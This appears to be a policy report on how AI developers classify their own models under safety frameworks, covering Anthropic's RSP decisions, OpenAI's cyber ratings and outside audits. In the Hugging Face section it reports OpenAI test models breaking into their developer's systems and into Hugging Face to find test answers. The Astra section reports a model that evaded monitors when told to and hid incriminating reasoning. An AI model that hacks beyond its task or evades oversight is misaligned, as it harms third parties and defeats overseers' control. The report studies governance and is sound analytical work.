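Leading AI companies already test their models for a few named dangers, but they judge the results themselves under safety frameworks, the published policies that contain their if-then commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but GovAI notes that they have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

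Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times, including five times in 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has had four versions since May 2024.

### From a named danger to a decision

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. The third covers models with enough access and autonomy, for example inside an AI company, to plausibly commit sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers models that automate or dramatically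 speed up research, and for now Anthropic applies it only to AI research.

Hacking is still not on the list, so this policy would not require anyone to settle the dispute over Heron. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats, but acknowledges an argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

For the dangers on the list, Anthropic's own experts assess the models and draft a Risk Report, which must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the threshold for each danger. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After approving the report, they send it and the colleagues' criticisms to the board and the Long-Term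 Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The company also publishes a redacted version.

Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. This rule clearly covers some unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report discussed an internal model that appeared more powerful than anything Anthropic sold.

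| Role | Who holds it at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Forecasting what a model can do | Staff experts |
| Deciding the classification | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Objecting | Staff, through feedback or anonymous reports of breaches; outside reviewers, in public comments |
| Withholding approval | The board and the trust, but only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk |
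| Changing the threshold | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the trust |

Anthropic's directors and trustees learn of a classification after the executives have made it, unless the company relies on an argument from marginal risk, which is that its models add little to the danger that its rivals' models already create. The Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusual number of roles: interpreting the policy, approving decisions under it and proposing changes to it.

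Staff who disagree have some protection. At least 200 employees see the full report, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the classifications were right.

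### Safety margins and early warnings

Anthropic's policy once had numerical safety margins, measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Three times the compute, used three times as efficiently, counts as nine times the effective compute. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic tested its models again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. A model that only just avoided the warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of that level.

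The time a margin provides depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example Anthropic uses in its policy, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If progress is twice as fast, the margin lasts less than five months.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not predict such margins with confidence using its methods. It had also finished one round of testing three days late and left out some basic elicitation techniques. The company judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

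The second version of the policy, issued that month, replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model. It kept the fourfold trigger but doubled the time limit to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance because, Anthropic explained, its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The company would instead make an "affirmative case" that each model was far enough from the threshold.

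These are reasonable complaints about rigid rules, and the old rules probably did lead to some hurried testing. But outsiders can check whether a company tested on time, and Anthropic had to admit it was three days late. The current policy has no fixed multiple of compute. Between regular reports, Anthropic must do a new analysis only if it considers a model "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, so violations would be hard to catch.

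Google DeepMind also tries to act before a model becomes dangerous. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes running "early-warning evaluations" and applying some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. After testing, the company explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added a second set of levels, "Tracked Capability Levels", in some areas.

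*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review of that update, welcomes the tracked levels and a stricter security standard. But it calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement, with little external accountability. Anthropic's policy sets out the roles in more detail and requires outside review in some cases. But both companies classify their own models and write the thresholds.

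### Claude Opus 4 and the standard of ruling out

Requiring an affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must apply the stricter safeguards if it cannot rule out the dangerous capability.

Anthropic classified its own model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It had ruled out that earlier models would give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical or biological weapons, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4. It therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. The safeguards include programs called classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, controls on trusted users' access, rewards for people who find ways round the classifiers, and tighter security for the model itself. Anthropic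 still maintains them and has never had to show that Opus 4 was dangerous.

The default favoured caution, and Anthropic followed it despite some burden to itself. But Anthropic also decided how strict the safeguards would be. On 14 May, shortly before the Opus 4 decision, a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded protection against all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. That may well be correct, but an overseer that sets both the threshold and the safeguards can make a positive finding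 less burdensome just before making one.

A correct classification also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards are on. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports an 11-month gap in these safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict because of it. The failure wasn't caused by a dispute about the models' capabilities, and better forecasts would not have prevented it.

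### Classification by staff survey

Anthropic's next hard case was deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning that it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had not. But the company acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

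The main problem was that the tests had become too easy. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models scored too near the top on most of its autonomy tests for the results to distinguish them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

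Five of the 16 respondents at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Afterward, 15 respondents put the chance below 50 percent, and one had never answered the question directly. The company's Risk Report nevertheless stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected and expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

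METR also objected that the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 percent, so respondents who believed 1 percent and 45 percent would have ticked the same box. Under Heron's 2 percent cut-off, those two beliefs lead to opposite decisions. It also criticized the survey's wording. Staff were told at the start that the survey would help to rule ASL-4, the next safety level, in or out, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also knew from its own trials that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

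The follow-up conversations seem to me the worst of these flaws, though METR rated them a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers indicated high risk. It did not follow up with anyone who had misread the question and wrongly answered "unlikely", so the corrections could only move the result toward lower risk.

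METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR based its view on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

Anthropic had also made the classification matter less. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly stronger model, whether or not the model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which would have required a similar analysis. When a safeguard takes little effort, as a written report does, a developer can avoid making a doubtful classification by applying it to every model near the threshold.

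### What the third version changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision. In earlier versions, it had promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, it had to pause, whatever its competitors did.

The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that can automate AI research, the company plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, and central records of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for threats. Under the much more demanding industry recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that neither teams backed by leading states nor its own insiders, including the chief executive, could use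 or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and now asks for arguments instead. According to GovAI's analysis, the earlier rule had given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

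Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on what rivals are doing. Anthropic will hold back a model that can automate AI research until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors' safeguards, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. The company therefore has no duty to delay when the evidence about rivals is inconclusive, whereas under the old policy doubt about a model's capabilities counted in favour of safeguards.

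The company can still pause in other circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider doing so. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the board and the trust must both approve.

GovAI sees a case for the change but warns that the new policy relies on self-reporting and that other companies may weaken their own commitments in response. The collective-action argument is right that a unilateral pause might achieve little, but it mainly supports having someone other than the developer decide. Anthropic more or less accepts this, writing that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

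### Defining a doubling of progress

The rewrite also removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, although the separate threshold for sabotage covers some of the same danger. The threshold for automated research is now met only if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

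Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. In its example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, because computing and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold. Dramatic acceleration would therefore require effective compute to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. If computing still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of their usual progress, so doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough.

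Anthropic compares its progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be improving its models today without AI, so even measuring past progress requires an estimate of that rate.

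Anthropic has had trouble settling on a definition of this threshold, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April it clarified that it meant doubled progress in overall capabilities, not doubled productivity. On 8 July it ruled that the threshold is not crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even when AI has made progress far faster than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a chip shortage cut growth in effective compute from ninefold to threefold a year, and AI researchers brought it back to ninefold. AI would account for half of all progress, measured in doublings, but the model would stay below the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown and the speed-up might keep cancelling each other out, so runaway acceleration would not necessarily follow.

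### A threshold met by expectation

The next Risk Report, published in August, described the company's models as of 15 July, a week after that revision. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic reported that it had not met the threshold but was less confident about this than before. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two.

The private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR saw the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's ninefold example, that would mean about 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold.

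METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. That range is too wide to show whether the rate had doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the same findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

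Anthropic changed its classification within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. A week later, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

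The last two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic classify its rate of progress as well as individual models, and do so should it "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expected doublings in the threshold is sensible, because by the time benchmark scores reveal faster progress, the company has already done the research that caused it. But the public cannot check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models, or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects and when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

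### The cost of a positive finding

The best argument for letting developers make the first classification is that no outsider could have classified Anthropic's rate of progress from public information. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR needed about 11 weeks of internal data and employee interviews, and was still very uncertain at the end.

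A developer that classifies its own model has a conflict of interest, because it also bears the burden of a positive classification. The August report shows how this conflict can matter without anyone lying. The public statement that the figure was less than two was literally true, since the figure was 1.97, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic did eventually make the declaration that seemed to be against its interests, nine months after it had removed the automatic pause. This fits its own account of its incentives, since a positive finding was easier to announce once it no longer threatened to stop the company's work. The timing is weak evidence for that account, though, because the case for acceleration had also become much stronger by November. The prospectus may have mattered as well. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of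 a prospectus, so the company has a reason to err towards disclosure that it lacks when writing a safety report.

Regime designers therefore have to consider the severity of the consequences when deciding how models are classified. Milder consequences make an honest finding more likely but protect the public less. To get both honest findings and strong safeguards, a regime has to take at least the borderline decisions away from developers or penalize them for getting those decisions wrong.

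Under Anthropic's policy, whether outside review is compulsory depends partly on how the company classifies its own model. Anthropic must commission a review only if a Risk Report covers a model it has placed above the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR examined the section on automated research at Anthropic's invitation.

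## Checking a developer's classification from outside

METR could review Anthropic's classifications because the company let it see internal evidence. Most outsiders have only the published policy and each model's safety report. OpenAI's ratings of its models' hacking ability are a good test of what outsiders can do with those documents. In November 2025, OpenAI rated its newest coding model below its first cyber threshold, and by September 2026 it had released a model above its second. Outside critics argued twice in that period that OpenAI had not followed its own rules.

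### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", so that attackers could do much more of what they already do. A model might remove them by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful security flaws.

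The Critical classification is for a new kind of threat. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

| Level | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|
| High | Apply strict security controls; safeguard the model against misuse before outside release; safeguard against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal use; help improve cyberdefence |
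| Critical | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards that would be good enough; keep the risk low enough during development, whether or not it plans a release |

The duty to halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, so the pause could be short if the company already knows what it wants to build.

OpenAI's staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs all the evidence, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable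 evaluators are available.

### From below High to High in eleven weeks

In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (18 November 2025), the safety report for a model that writes software, OpenAI rated the model very capable at cybersecurity but below its High threshold. It also forecast that models would cross that threshold "in the near future". On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

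OpenAI relied on three sets of tests: hacking puzzles for professionals, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. It considered strong results on all three necessary for a High rating, but not sufficient. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It did no better than its predecessor on the puzzles and only slightly better on the web flaws (90 percent against 87). Its largest gain was on the simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor.

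A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent on each attempt would pass a scenario 56 percent of the time. This standard makes sense for ruling an ability out, because an attacker can also try 16 times, but it would be too lenient for proving that a model is reliable.

There was also evidence against High capability. Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of High capability, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule the capability out. Anthropic had used the same standard for Claude Opus 4.

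### A disputed condition

Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that a High cyber rating requires. OpenAI argued that those safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that this model lacked that autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In the model's system card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

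The disputed wording is in two neighbouring columns of the framework's entry for High cyber capability. One column describes the risk and the other lists the safeguards.

| Wording in the framework | If High alone triggers the safeguards (Midas Project) | If autonomy is also necessary (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk | One reason why High cyber capability is dangerous | A condition that carries over to the safeguards |
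| Safeguards: protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | Due for every model rated High for cyber | Due only if the model can also act alone for long periods |

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. A separate entry for long-range autonomy proposes a misalignment report for models that have this capability and are High or Critical in any area. On OpenAI's reading, the cyber entry would largely repeat that one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary written when the framework came out, ten months before the dispute, also took cyber to be the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

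OpenAI's reading fits the framework's purpose, because a model that loses track of its plan after an hour is less able to sabotage the company that runs it, even if it is very good at hacking.

Even on that reading, somebody had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, which its own experts then confirmed. In the same document, it described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. The framework defines long-range autonomy roughly as the ability to carry out a long attack with nobody directing it,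 and none of this proves that the model could do that.

OpenAI therefore used opposite defaults for the two abilities. It assumed the model might be High at hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked autonomy because it hadn't seen enough evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the way it treated hacking, the framework would have required the misalignment safeguards on either reading.

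The answer mattered in practice. OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, which it said would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. It was accelerating work on better monitoring.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which EU regulators have been investigating, began during a test of how well several OpenAI models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models broke into parts of the company's own research systems, and into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. No human directed them to do so. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. On the day OpenAI disclosed its role, Fortune (2026)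 reported that the company's most powerful public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw a model reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security breach on 16 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Although a developer knows more about its models than any outsider, the people who had to respond in this case did not understand what their colleagues had already seen.

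The attack raised the question of whether the models were Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt their development under its own policy. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three critics on this question. Calvin thought the research model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading of the policy. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the models were not Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating and promised a technical report.

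The first of the two routes to Critical is hard to establish from this incident. Johnston acknowledged that flaws "of all severity levels" might have to include deeper ones, such as those that give control over an operating system's core. Successful attacks on two companies are also weak evidence that a model could break into *many* critical systems.

The second route fits the facts much better, and a model needs to meet only one. OpenAI had given the models a set of test problems. The models chose the outside targets themselves, worked out how to reach them and used previously unknown flaws to do so. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, since the models found some of its users' login details exposed on the internet. It could also have argued that the definition refers to a single model, while in July many copies shared their discoveries and divided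 up the work. That would be a poor reason for a lower rating, because anyone who can run one copy can usually run many.

OpenAI has not published a rating for the research model, though it said in August that it had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Its long account of the incident, published on 26 August, describes how the research model behaved and how the company responded, but gives no rating. OpenAI quarantined the model and delayed other training, which are some of the precautions that a Critical rating would have required.

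The framework may not have required a rating. Formal classification normally comes before deployment, and OpenAI had no plans to deploy this model. The framework also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier, but the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Unless the group steps in, development can continue as normal. That default matters most for unreleased research models, which may be a developer's most capable models.

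The attack also weakened OpenAI's position in the February dispute. The models had worked independently for days, so it would be hard to claim that they lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI acknowledged that it already monitored the written reasoning of many internal models but had not done so in these tests. It calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. For internal use, the High entry requires misalignment safeguards only in "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI might still argue that a test doesn't qualify.

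### Astra and the first Critical rating

On 7 August, while the argument about the research model continued, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tighter security, monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, and a pause in internal work with the model where that work did not yet meet the new standard.

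OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These were substantial burdens, and no law or regulator had required OpenAI to take them on.

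On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that experts had seen the model find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turn them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August. Two days after the rating, it released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra but initially limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The release came only 27 days after OpenAI first reported that Critical capability was possible.

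OpenAI had some evidence for its confidence. It built a test from the hardest problems in the July evaluation and placed tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI later added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

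OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls, so it is unclear whether this counted as halting development. OpenAI could fairly argue that it had to stop only until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it also decided for itself which safeguards were adequate, and outsiders cannot check that decision from the published documents alone. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and two weeks later it rated Astra under the existing definition.

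### What California can enforce

Until 2026, this would have been a dispute about voluntary promises. California's SB 53 now requires the large developers it covers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer will prevent catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers may not make misleading statements about their compliance. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken both this law and its own policy by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards.

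Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Nolan reports that the total could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious a breach is and how long it lasts. In the earlier example, delaying Heron for 90 days would have cost $50 million, so a developer that compared only the fine with the cost of delay would release the model and risk the fine. Bad publicity and lost government contracts might worry the developer more than the fine.

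OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Nolan's follow-up article in July mentioned no enforcement action.

Johnston called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it is honest about the plan and sticks to it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law therefore makes a developer's promises binding but lets the developer write most of the thresholds. If a threshold is vague, the attorney general has to prove what it means in a case against the company that wrote it.

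Legislators could shift that burden by requiring ambiguous safety frameworks to be interpreted against the developer that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. OpenAI would then have had to apply the misalignment safeguards in February unless it had clarified the wording before releasing the model, as the Midas Project thought it should have. Developers might respond by promising less, so the law would need to require some minimum content in the frameworks.

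In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. According to the document, the Preparedness Framework remains in use and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If only the new document counts as the framework that SB 53 requires, California may be unable to penalize OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

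### Evaluators inside the companies

The Midas Project and Encode could compare OpenAI's published statements with its published results, but they couldn't test the research model or see what the Safety Advisory Group had discussed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments likewise rely on public information and products. When developers grant deeper access, they can substantially influence an assessment's timing and scope, and what the assessors publish.

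Giving outside testers access to a model doesn't give them authority over the developer's decisions. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours looking for ways round the model's safeguards and found a single message that, with repeated attempts, got it to answer most of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI reported this in the system card and released the model. It had also judged that similar weaknesses found by testers it hired didn't justify a delay, because other layers of protection remained. OpenAI describes outside testers' evaluations as a supplement to the ones it carries out under its framework.

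METR has examined developers more closely than most outside evaluators have. Each company participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model, so it could cover cases like OpenAI's research model, which never came up for a release decision. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it free use of their models.

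Anthropic and OpenAI have each given outside evaluators a longer-term place inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire study how AI models behave or what goes on inside them.

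| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Power over the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report, early 2026 | Best internal models and private information, for one assessment | The company approves which private facts become public | None |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much like an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each one | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | None |

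METR has the stronger position at Anthropic, mainly because its wide access there lets it look for problems that nobody thought to put in a contract. A narrow scope can leave out the disputed question. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, independently investigated the Hugging Face incident, but their task was to examine why the models misbehaved, not whether OpenAI should have rated them Critical. Redactions can also weaken an outside assessment, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

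The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR's staff can only write a report. At both companies, executives still make the final decision.

An outside report can still change how a developer classifies its model. Anthropic declared that it had crossed its threshold for automated research within days of METR's October assessment, whereas OpenAI kept to its reading of the misalignment rule after public criticism from the Midas Project. OpenAI again cited both hacking ability and autonomy in Astra's system card as the reasons its framework required safeguards for internal use. Access to private evidence may explain the difference, since a company can't easily dismiss a critic who has seen its data. But these are only two cases, and Anthropic's duties to investors may have mattered too.

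### Compulsory audits from 2028

Both companies invited their evaluators and could presumably decline to renew the arrangements. Illinois will make annual independent audits mandatory for large frontier developers starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the law, SB 315, as the first state law to require such audits.

How much the audits help with a disputed rating will depend on what the auditors examine. In February, an auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its procedures would have found test results, a review by the Safety Advisory Group and a published system card. To resolve the dispute, the auditor would have had to interpret the framework and judge whether the evidence about autonomy was good enough. Brundage and colleagues recommend this more demanding kind of audit, in which auditors would compare a company's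 practice with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, and would choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's.

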